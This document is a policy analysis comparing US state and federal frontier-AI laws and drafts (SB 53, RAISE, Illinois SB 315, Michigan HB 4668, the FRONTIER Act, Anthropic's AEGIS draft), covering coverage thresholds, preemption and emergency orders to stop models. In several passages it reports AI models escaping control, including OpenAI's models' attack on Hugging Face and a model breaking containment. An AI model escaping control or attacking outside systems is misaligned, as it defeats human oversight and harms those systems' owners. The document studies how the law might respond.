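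Revenue has practical advantages. Companies already calculate it for tax and accounting, whereas the original Act relied on each developer's own assessment of its compute cost at market prices. A company with $500 million in sales can also afford compliance staff, while a start-up may have spent nearly all its money on chips.

Cheaper computing would also have narrowed the original Act's coverage, as it would have with SB 1047. The software company in the table falls outside the Act only because its chips cost $1 an hour. At $2, the same training run would have cost $167 million and the company would have been a large developer. New York avoided this problem by removing the minimum cost.

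New York could have kept that improvement without exempting laboratories that have no sales. It could have defined a large frontier developer as one that passes 10^26 operations and has either $500 million in revenue or a large training budget. Few companies would be affected today, because few models have passed 10^26 operations. More companies will be affected if computing gets cheaper, because a start-up will need less funding to train a frontier model before its first sale.

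The amended law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to, and it has no equivalent of the old rule on transfers. Read literally, it does not cover a company that buys a failed start-up's model and offers it to the public without training it much further.

### What New York lost with the distillation clause

At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the general cutoff. The distillation clause so covered much smaller models than the rest of the Act, because distillation transfers capability at low cost. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act has such a clause.

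The main loss is coverage of large companies' smaller models. The $8 million distilled model in the table takes about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Under the original Act, its developer would have had to test it and report incidents involving it. Under the amended law it is not a frontier model, so it needs no transparency report and cannot pose a "catastrophic risk" as the law defines the term, even if it can do nearly everything the larger model can. The amended law counts fine-tuning and other modifications toward a model's total compute, but distillation trains a different model, so the operations used to train the larger model probably don't count.

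That gap could affect many users, because smaller models are cheaper to run and companies often sell them more widely. A careful developer would probably notice a dangerous ability when testing the larger model. But safeguards do not always carry over in distillation, and the law does not require the developer to check whether they did.

The clause would have done much less about a small company that copied a rival's best model, because the company would have had no duties until it had spent more than $100 million on frontier models. The definition was also narrow, covering only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples, and only when the result was a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A company that copied a competitor's model through its public outputs might not know that model's size, or whether its training had used more than 10^26 operations and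 cost more than $100 million.

The legislature could have covered small distillers only by dropping the $100 million total for them, which would have given a start-up that spent $6 million on one model the same duties as OpenAI. It had chosen not to do that even before Hochul's rewrite. Removing the clause therefore weakened the law for large developers' smaller models, but the law had never covered much copying by outsiders.

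### Illinois: the same thresholds with an audit

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same figures as California and New York: 10^26 operations, $500 million in revenue, and more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. It follows New York on the 72-hour deadline, the ownership statements and the maximum fines.

The main difference is a yearly audit by an independent third party. Audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks and public disclosure. The developer then has 30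 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An auditor in Illinois will be able to check claims that outsiders in California have to take on trust. For example, an auditor with access to internal records could settle the dispute over whether OpenAI assigned its models the risk tiers it had promised. But the audit only checks whether a company has followed its own framework and made the required disclosures. It doesn't certify that the company's models are safe, and it doesn't cover incident reporting, which is in another section of the Act.

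The audit requirement makes the revenue cutoff more important than it is in California. A developer with revenue of $499 million needs no auditor and isn't subject to the fines. With slightly more revenue, it must pay for an audit every year and can be fined up to $1 million if it doesn't get one.

Illinois has other differences from its neighbours in this field:

- **Start dates.** Incident reporting, transparency reports, ownership statements and whistleblower protections begin in January 2027, but the duty to have a safety framework begins a year later. For 2027, then, the Act asks for summaries of assessments made under a framework that it does not yet require. Companies that already comply with SB 53 will have one.
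- **Whistleblowers.** Safety staff have protection from retaliation, and large developers must give anonymous internal complainants monthly updates. New York's amended law has no such protections. Cooley lists them, along with an audit, among the things New York's rewrite removed, but neither was in the text that the legislature passed.
- **Universities.** The Act has no exemption for academic research. Its definition of a "person" refers to nongovernmental organisations, so a private university could be a frontier developer, while a state university might be able to argue that it is not one.
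- **Local rules.** Only the state may regulate frontier models, so Chicago cannot set a lower threshold of its own.

A company can also comply by following a federal standard that Illinois has designated as equivalent, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the standard must require audits at least as strict as the state's own. Congress may instead override the state laws.

Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three states' shared definitions a de facto national standard, because developers sell the same models everywhere. But each state wrote the figures into its own statute. If California changes its cutoff after its Department of Technology's first review, the cutoffs in New York and Illinois will stay the same until their legislatures change them,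 and the three laws will lose the uniformity that Hochul and the companies wanted.

### Michigan's spending test

Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) on 24 June 2025. It covers a developer that has built at least one general-purpose model with $5 million or more of compute, and whose models from the preceding 12 months used at least $100 million of compute in total. The bill values compute at US cloud market prices at the time the developer used it.

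The Michigan bill sets no minimum number of training operations, so it is broader than the other states' laws at current prices. A company that trains two models in a year with 5 × 10^25 operations each spends about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. The bill would cover that company, but neither model counts as a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois. The company's safety protocol would also have to cover its smaller models, although the company could exclude those that pose limited risk if it explained how it chose them. A large company's distilled models would therefore be covered without a special clause.

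The 12-month limit creates a different problem, because that company stops being a large developer if it spends only $40 million on new models over the following year, even if millions of people still use its older ones. The original RAISE Act added up spending without a time limit, so a company that became a large developer remained one. Cheaper computing would also narrow the Michigan bill's coverage over time, as it would have narrowed SB 1047's, unless developers raised their spending.

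The bill sets its harm threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. It includes cyberattacks that a model only assists, which SB 53 leaves out. The bill would also require yearly audits and a public risk report at least every 90 days.

Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported that the bill had support in both parties but was unlikely to advance. At a hearing in September 2025, the state's main business lobby called the bill's requirements burdensome and impractical and objected to separate rules in each state, according to the Michigan Chamber's *House panel considers sweeping bill to regulate AI* (2025). MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025) shows the bill passing through three House committees that month without a vote by the full House.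 The last action listed in LegiList's *HB 4668* is a referral back to the Committee on Communications and Technology on 19 March 2026. The bill's duties were to begin in January 2026, and the bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the two-year session ends this December.

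## The federal FRONTIER Act: three tiers by revenue and spending

The FRONTIER Act would create a single national law on catastrophic AI risk. It combines a revenue test like California's with a spending test somewhat like the one New York dropped to decide which developers have the heavier duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026.

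The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the two published on 4 June. The draft used California's revenue cutoff. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed outside body to check it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft covered so many subjects, from teacher training to fraud, that it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the two split it into separate bills. They took comments on the frontier AI provisions for seven weeks, according to a release archived by Capitol Releases, and replaced the single revenue cutoff with three tiers.

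### The tiers and their duties

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Revenue and spending determine whether the developer belongs in a higher tier. Developers in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties added |
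|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Write, publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register and disclose owners; send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use |
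| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether the company's safeguards are adequate |

In the middle tier, an auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, as in Illinois. In the top tier, a verification organisation assesses whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that perfectly follows a weak framework could pass the audit but fail the verification.

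A company that failed would not necessarily have to change anything. It would have 14 days to tell the verification organisation what it planned to do, and the organisation would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill fines companies that skip these steps, but it does not expressly require companies to make the recommended changes. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order only if the risk was imminent.

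The bottom tier has fewer duties than the others but, unlike California's bottom tier, it carries fines. Any frontier developer that breaks the rules on reports and incidents could be fined up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. A start-up that published a required report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

Companies in all three tiers must also report more incidents than SB 53 requires. They must report theft of a model's parameters and loss of control over a model even if nobody is hurt, so the bill would probably have required OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses California's casualty and damage figures but adds a model's help in making a "cyber weapon", which could cover some of the human-directed attacks that SB 53 leaves out.

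### What counts as development spending

"AI-related development expenditures" are amounts that a company pays or incurs to develop, train, fine-tune, modify, secure or evaluate AI. This definition covers much more than the compute costs counted under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. It also includes salaries, data, failed experiments and work on models that never approach 10^26 operations, so a laboratory whose final training runs cost $200 million could easily pass $1 billion.

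Spending counts in full when a company incurs it, regardless of how the company accounts for it. If a company buys chips for $900 million and spreads the cost over five years in its accounts, the whole $900 million still counts at the time it is incurred. Without this rule, a developer could stay below the threshold for years by treating its largest purchases as long-term assets.

Shared costs are harder to divide, because the same chips often train models and then run them for customers, which is not on the bill's list. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on chips over three years and nothing else on AI. If it attributes 35% of that to development, it has spent $1.05 billion and meets the spending test, but at 30% the figure is $900 million and it doesn't. The bill gives no method for dividing the cost, and a company near the threshold would have reason to choose a low share.

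Safety spending also counts toward the threshold, which gives developers a small incentive to spend less on safety. A company that had spent $980 million would cross the spending threshold if it paid $30 million for outside safety tests. Few companies will be that close, and excluding safety spending would be worse, because developers would relabel ordinary research as safety research.

### Affiliates and the 36-month period

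The bill adds the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates to its own, so a company can't avoid a tier by splitting itself up. Without this rule, a technology group could train its models in one subsidiary, buy chips through another and sell the product through a third, and perhaps no single subsidiary would meet both the revenue and spending thresholds.

The definition of an affiliate looks faulty, however. It covers companies that control one another, or share an owner, "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a parent company that owns its AI laboratory directly. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control. Congress presumably means to do the same, but as the bill stands, a court would have to decide.

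On the first day of each month, developers would check their totals for the previous 36 months. New duties would therefore apply to a growing company sooner than under SB 53's calendar-year test. Once the law's first-year deadlines had passed, a company that became large in April would have to publish a framework within 90 days, while in California it might not have to until the following January. A developer that cut its spending would eventually drop to a lower tier, though more slowly than under Michigan's 12-month test.

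The longer period also makes the revenue figures smaller than they look. Fifty million dollars over three years averages about $17 million a year, one-thirtieth of California's cutoff, and the top tier's $5 billion averages about $1.7 billion a year, more than three times that cutoff.

### Why a developer must pass both tests

The spending test excludes businesses with large sales that do little AI development, and the revenue test excludes laboratories that spend heavily before they have customers. The table compares the results under the FRONTIER Act and SB 53 for five invented developers. Each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and has had steady annual revenue for three years.

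| Developer | Annual revenue | AI spending over three years | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank that trained one model | $20 billion | $400 million | Heavier duties | Bottom tier |
| Start-up with early sales | $200 million | $2 billion | Light duties | Large |
| Laboratory with no sales | None | $12 billion | Light duties | Bottom tier |
| Established AI company | $1.2 billion | $12 billion | Heavier duties | Large |
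| Technology group | $100 billion | $60 billion | Heavier duties | Very large |

The spending test handles the start-up better than California's law does, because the start-up has a large research programme but modest sales. The test also eases the bank's obligations, but the case for that is weaker because the bank's model may be as dangerous as anyone else's.

The bill's clearest mistake is that the laboratory with no sales needs no safety framework, audit or registration, even though it has spent as much as the established AI company and may have a better model. A company that can spend $12 billion on AI can afford an audit whether or not it has customers. The $50 million revenue test exempts hardly any small businesses that the $1 billion spending test doesn't already exempt. It mainly exempts well-funded laboratories that keep their models to themselves or give them away. Congress could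 correct this by using the spending test alone for the middle tier.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill creates a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who "may by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds after public comment but cannot lower them below the figures in the statute. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision and the reasons for it. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation.

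The clause's stated aim is broader than this power. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and excludes the rest. The bill lists factors to consider, including progress in algorithms and hardware, training costs, and inflation. Some would justify raising a threshold, but others could justify lowering one.

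| Change | Problem if the thresholds stay the same | Remedy | Could the Under Secretary do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices rise | The dollar thresholds cover smaller companies | Raise the dollar figures | Yes |
| Many models above 10^26 prove harmless | The law covers too many developers | Raise the compute figure | Yes |
| Better methods produce dangerous models with less compute | Dangerous models fall below 10^26 | Lower the compute figure | No |
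| Cheaper chips reduce the cost of a dangerous model | Its developer stays below $1 billion | Lower the spending figure | No |

Suppose that in 2027 a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and that two years later better methods produce the same ability with a fifth of the compute, or 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The second model's developer would have no duties if it had trained nothing larger. In the next review, the Under Secretary could find that this developer's activities present catastrophic risk, which is the clause's condition for proper coverage, but could still only raise the threshold or leave it unchanged.

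It is also unclear whether the Under Secretary could undo an increase that proved to be a mistake. Agencies can usually repeal their own regulations, which would restore the figure in the statute, but a company the law no longer covered could argue that the clause authorises only increases.

One defence of the clause is that it gives small developers certainty, because only Congress could bring them under the law, not a future official who read the evidence aggressively. SB 1047's fixed dollar figures served the same purpose. But the compute threshold starts high, since only a few models had passed it by May 2026. A power only to raise thresholds would make sense if they started low and the main danger were soon covering too many firms. A better compromise would let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold for developers that had already spent $1 billion on AI, without affecting start-ups.

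### Regulating companies instead of models

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the general case for regulating large AI companies instead of individual models. Much of what makes a frontier developer safe or dangerous is not specific to one model. A company with poor security can have any of its models stolen, and a company that lets AI agents run its research without supervision takes a risk that a report on a single product won't describe. Rules on security, internal use and management are easier to apply to a whole company.

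Company spending is also harder to game than the compute total of one model. A developer can lower that total by dividing its work among several models, distilling a large model into a small one, or disputing which operations count, but three years of spending still includes all of that work. A company can also see well in advance that its spending is approaching $1 billion. In a release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, the bill's supporters also argue that tying coverage to large research budgets spares smaller firms unnecessary red tape.

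The FRONTIER Act adopts only part of this approach. It uses company size to reduce the number of developers with heavy duties, but doesn't extend those duties to everything dangerous that a large developer makes. Because the bill keeps the 10^26 compute cutoff, a company could spend $15 billion on AI and remain outside the law if none of its models passed that cutoff. A qualifying company's framework has to cover only its frontier models, so it can leave out smaller distilled ones, as under New York's amended law. Michigan's bill comes closer to the full approach because it has no compute cutoff for individual models.

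Small firms can also build dangerous models, which is a serious objection to this whole approach and to California's revenue cutoff. Supporters can reply that the largest companies usually reach a new capability first, so regulating them warns governments before smaller firms catch up. That is a good reason to start with large companies, but it doesn't protect anyone once a small firm has the capability. The warning is useful only if someone can then extend the law to the small firm, and the bill's updating clause prevents regulators from doing that.

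Spending totals would also be hard to verify, because many AI developers are private companies that do not publish detailed accounts and the bill has no procedure for checking their figures. It would require the Commerce Department to publish a list of registered large developers, but a company that decided it was not large would not register. Outsiders would notice if a famous company was missing from the list, but they might not notice if a laboratory with no public product was missing.

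Company-based coverage therefore suits duties about how a company operates, such as security, governance and audits. It is much less suited to deciding which models need tests for dangerous abilities.

### How the bill would preempt state laws

States could no longer adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not "new", but the sponsors' stated purpose and the ban on enforcing such laws both weigh against that argument.

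States could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI rests on public nuisance and unfair competition, so such claims would probably survive. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they fall outside the three areas. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, unlike the June draft.

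The FRONTIER Act preempts fewer state laws than the June draft would have, but its preemption has no end date. The draft would have overridden any state law aimed specifically at the development of AI models, and both this preemption and the federal transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

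At a December panel, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year preemption that he attributed to the federal bill. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year limit is in the June draft, but his objection applies more strongly to a permanent rule. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, answered that companies need one standard for all 50 states and that conflicting rules are especially costly for small businesses.

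The start dates create a shorter gap in enforcement. The preemption clause would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their first frameworks and arrange audits. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its framework requirement months before the federal one took effect.

The bill bars state rules on AI developers of any size, but its own duties begin at 10^26 operations. If smaller models became dangerous, the one-way updating clause would prevent the Under Secretary from lowering that threshold, and preemption might prevent states from acting. A state could argue that it may still require safety plans for smaller models, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk that only frontier models can pose. That argument would not apply to incident reporting, because the bill bars states from requiring reports on safety incidents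 involving any AI model.

### Status in December 2026

The bill has not become law. LegiScan lists six sponsors, three from each party, and referrals to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. Obernolte told Saxena in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the bill might join a package ready for a floor vote in December. No committee appears to have held a hearing by early December. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

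Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan has started to rewrite the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), it would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, an enforcement power the present verification procedure lacks.

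The largest change is "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal one does. Trahan proposed it in an outline released on 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If a lower compute cutoff counted as more protective, California could cover developers that the federal thresholds miss, and the one-way updating clause would do much less harm.

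Comparing whole laws would be difficult, though, because SB 53 is weaker than the federal bill on incident deadlines but stronger on whistleblowers. Congress would have to specify whether courts should compare each provision separately. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier AI rules but considers the scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Any bill will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

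## Casualty and damage figures as a condition for stopping a model or limiting liability

California's SB 53 uses the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion mainly to tell large developers which dangers to plan for. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures to limit what the federal government may do. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop training, releasing or internally using a frontier model, but only if that activity presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Setting the figures too high in a planning law means that some safety plans leave out a danger, while in a law on emergency orders it may mean that the government has to leave a dangerous model running.

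### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The power would apply to every frontier developer, including a laboratory with no sales, which the bill exempts from its safety framework and audit requirements. An order could cover a whole model or only certain users, purposes or means of access. It could also let the model run if particular safeguards are in place.

The Secretary would have to start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination of risk. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. A final order would require a written finding of the facts and the main reasons. If the department had published methods for judging such risks, it would also have to apply them in a technical assessment.

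Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. Under the text printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, the timetable would be:

- The developer has until 11 March to apply for a hearing.
- If it applies on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 10 April. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
- The provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days, unless a final order has replaced it.
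- A final order issued on 15 April lapses on 14 July, after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal needs a new finding on the facts at that time.

Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so an order that lapsed after 45 days might never come before a judge. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The federal district court in Washington, D.C. could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but judges applying that standard usually defer to an agency's view of the evidence. A developer that disobeyed an order could owe $10 million for each day of each violation, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

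An order would also cover models that the developer later trained in substantial part on the stopped model's outputs. This closes a gap in the bill's coverage threshold, because training a distilled model usually takes far fewer than 10^26 operations. The order would not bind an unconnected company that had copied the model by training on its public outputs.

### What has to be imminent

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the figures. Read literally, a present risk meets this definition even if the harm is years away. If a model could help somebody make a pathogen at any time in the next two years, the risk exists today, and the Secretary would not have to predict that an attack will happen soon.

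A developer would answer that this makes the word "imminent" pointless, because almost every catastrophic risk would then justify an emergency order. Congress presumably wanted to distinguish risks that call for a plan from risks that call for a shutdown. The text supports the Secretary's reading, although the section's title refers to emergency orders, which supports the developer's. The sponsors could settle this by stating how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

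Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order issued on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. This limit on officials applies only to orders issued on that ground, and the events of June 2026 show why that matters.

### The export-control action of June 2026

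On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5. The company took them offline for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

Export-control law is meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals. It contains no casualty or damage figure, so the government could act without finding that the models were likely to hurt anybody. Anthropic wrote afterwards that the government should block models only through a fair and transparent evaluation. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February, which gave it particular cause for concern.

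Section 8 might not have prevented the June action. Commerce would have had to follow the section's procedure if it had said that the models could soon cause a catastrophic cyberattack, but not if it had cited access by foreign governments. In the second case, Anthropic could have argued that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason, but it would have needed evidence of what officials were thinking. An official who wanted to avoid hearings and time limits would have an incentive to cite a different ground.

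### Anthropic's draft and its court order

In the autumn, Anthropic gave a few congressional offices its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act, which became public in mid-October. According to CNA, which draws on a Politico report, the draft contains a narrower power to stop models. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., for an order, and no other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model.

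| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce, with court review of final orders | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | The same |
| Causes that count | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and some other crimes; escape from control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; escape from control |
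| Timing | "Present or impending" risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk |

The draft calls this kind of danger an "enumerated risk". Outside evaluators, paid by the developers and registered with Commerce, would have to report any imminent enumerated risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended these terms in a statement. Thezvi reproduces and disputes it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the figures came directly from California law, that they did not absolve companies of liability, and that the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical hazards, but thought the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need safeguards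 against abuse.

The reported draft takes its casualty and damage figures from California's SB 53 but covers fewer causes of harm. It omits help with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which SB 53 includes. Commerce would therefore have no ground for an order if a model could soon help someone release nerve gas in a railway station, however many people were at risk. The use of these figures in SB 53 also doesn't show that they suit a new purpose. California's legislators chose them for a law about plans and disclosure, under which a developer has to consider any foreseeable and material risk and nobody has to prove anything to a judge.

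### The objections to the draft

thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had worked on SB 1047. Calvin objected that the draft would take away states' powers to stop a model while setting a very high bar for the federal government to do so. By his account, Commerce could get a federal order only by showing an imminent risk above the casualty or damage figure and explaining in detail why no alternative to a shutdown would prevent the catastrophe. The court would give that explanation no deference. It would also have to consider the harm a shutdown would do to the developer and others, but would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

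Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model. This is doubtful for the federal government, since no existing statute was written to let it ask a court to stop a dangerous model. His objection is much stronger for the states. He most harshly criticized a provision that, as he read it, would prevent states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to avert a catastrophe. Eight states, according to thezvi, are already suing OpenAI for an order against further testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, and the draft could defeat such a request.

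This also limits Cimino's point about liability. The draft may leave victims free to sue for damages after a disaster, but ordinary liability law also lets courts order someone to stop, which is more useful when the feared harm is irreversible. The FRONTIER Act is less restrictive here, because its exclusive procedure binds only federal officials and it preserves general state laws.

Mother Jones (2026) criticised the figures as too high. Under the draft, the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and fraud would not count at all. The magazine's claim that the government could not regulate such a model is overstated, because duties to test and report would still apply. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident AI companies have disclosed has involved widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

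thezvi took OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face as the test case and argued that it would not have triggered anything under the draft. That is probably wrong about reporting, because Cimino said the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. It is less clear for the power to stop a model. The break-in fell far below $1 billion, but the question for the court would be what the model might do next, and an escape that did little damage can be evidence that a worse one is possible. Commerce would still have to persuade a judge that the worse one was imminent.

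### Why Anthropic might want a high bar

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gives Commerce almost no power to make rules and a much weaker power to shut models down. He also gave the best reason for limiting these powers, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them more easily than any others in the bill. Anthropic had experienced something like this in June.

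Requiring a court order protects directly against that danger, because a judge can ask for evidence, compare the company's treatment with that of its rivals, and refuse an order that looks like punishment. The casualty figure does much less to help Congress restrain a hostile administration, since an official acting in bad faith can nearly always describe a way in which a capable model might injure 51 people. The figure may also lead an official acting in good faith to disregard a well-supported forecast of 30 injuries.

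According to Cimino, the draft would also not replace export controls, the power the government used against Anthropic. Export controls have no casualty threshold and need no prior order from a judge. A future administration could still do what this one did in June, but officials with a genuine safety concern and no foreign-policy ground would have to meet all the conditions Calvin lists.

thezvi wants the reverse arrangement for emergencies, in which the government takes a model down first and the parties argue afterwards. He points out that workplace safety law, Cimino's own comparison, lets the government obtain a temporary restraining order without notice to the employer. He concedes that the risk of abuse is real, and says that the improvised action in June permanently damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. A short, mistaken shutdown is therefore not free, but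 a formal procedure with a quick hearing would probably do less damage than the improvised one did.

### A bar on size and a bar on probability

An order to stop a model can be hard to get if the law sets a bar on size, which requires the feared harm to be large, or a bar on probability, which requires it to be likely, or likely soon. The three hypothetical models below show how differently these bars work. The average for each model is the chance of an incident in the next month multiplied by the number of people it would kill or seriously injure.

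| Model | Chance of an incident | Casualties if it happens | Average casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30 | 27 |
| B | 60% | 60 | 36 |
| C | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 |

If a law requires both more than 50 casualties and harm that is more likely than not, the government can stop only model B. The casualty threshold excludes model A, even though an incident is almost certain. Model C does not meet the probability requirement, although its average toll is about 28 times that of model B.

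Without a minimum amount of harm, a single death connected with a chatbot could justify an emergency order against a product that hundreds of millions of people use, even though courts have other ways to deal with one death. A minimum probability is also useful because all capable models have some chance of contributing to a disaster, and the government could otherwise stop any of them. But applying both conditions strictly could prevent the government from acting against the catastrophes that legislators most fear, which are very large but unlikely in any given month.

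Whether the likelihood or the size of the harm matters more depends on the danger. Almost any successful release of a contagious pathogen could injure more than 50 people, so the parties would argue about how likely a release was. With cyberattacks, they would often dispute the size of the harm too. Commerce might show that an attack on a hospital network was nearly certain and still fail to meet the size condition because it expected $300 million in damage and fewer than 50 casualties.

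Probability is also much harder to prove before the event. Tests can show that a model helps novices through most of the steps of growing a virus, but not how many people want to do it, how many of those would get round the model's safeguards, or how many would fail for lack of equipment. Such numbers would normally come from past cases, but no AI-assisted attack on this scale has happened. A strict requirement to prove likelihood therefore protects developers most when the danger has no precedent.

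The quality of the evidence would depend on who collects it. thezvi notes that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source inside the company. Bullock objects that the draft does not require evaluators to have a licence, so they could compete for business by being lenient. The FRONTIER Act does license the organisations that assess the largest developers. These organisations must tell the Secretary within 72 hours if they find that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

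Another section of that Act contains a better test. When a verification organisation judges a very large developer's safeguards, it must compare the likelihood and size of the model's expected benefits with those of its catastrophic risks. Under that test, model C would be the most worrying of the three. Section 8 could use this test for final orders, with the casualty figure as one consideration, and continue to allow short provisional orders on weaker evidence.

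### How Anthropic's position has changed

In June, Anthropic (2026) had offered a different solution to the problem of proof in its Advanced AI Framework, on which it based the draft. The framework starts from a compute cutoff of 10^25 operations and recommends SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Under one of its several options for blocking models, an agency could forbid a developer to release further models if the developer had not published a required risk report, had used an unqualified evaluator, or had given the evaluator too little time or access. The ban would last until the developer corrected the fault.

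None of those three grounds requires a forecast of casualties. An agency can prove that a report is missing, and a developer can avoid the penalty by publishing one. A fourth ground concerned danger, but it applied when the developer or its evaluator found a "significant" risk, and it did not mention imminence. The framework also suggested limiting the agency to these grounds, so that it could not act on its own opinion of a model. According to CNA, the October draft allowed a model to be blocked only for an imminent risk of harm above the casualty and damage figures. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, called the draft weaker than the June framework and in places weaker than existing state laws.

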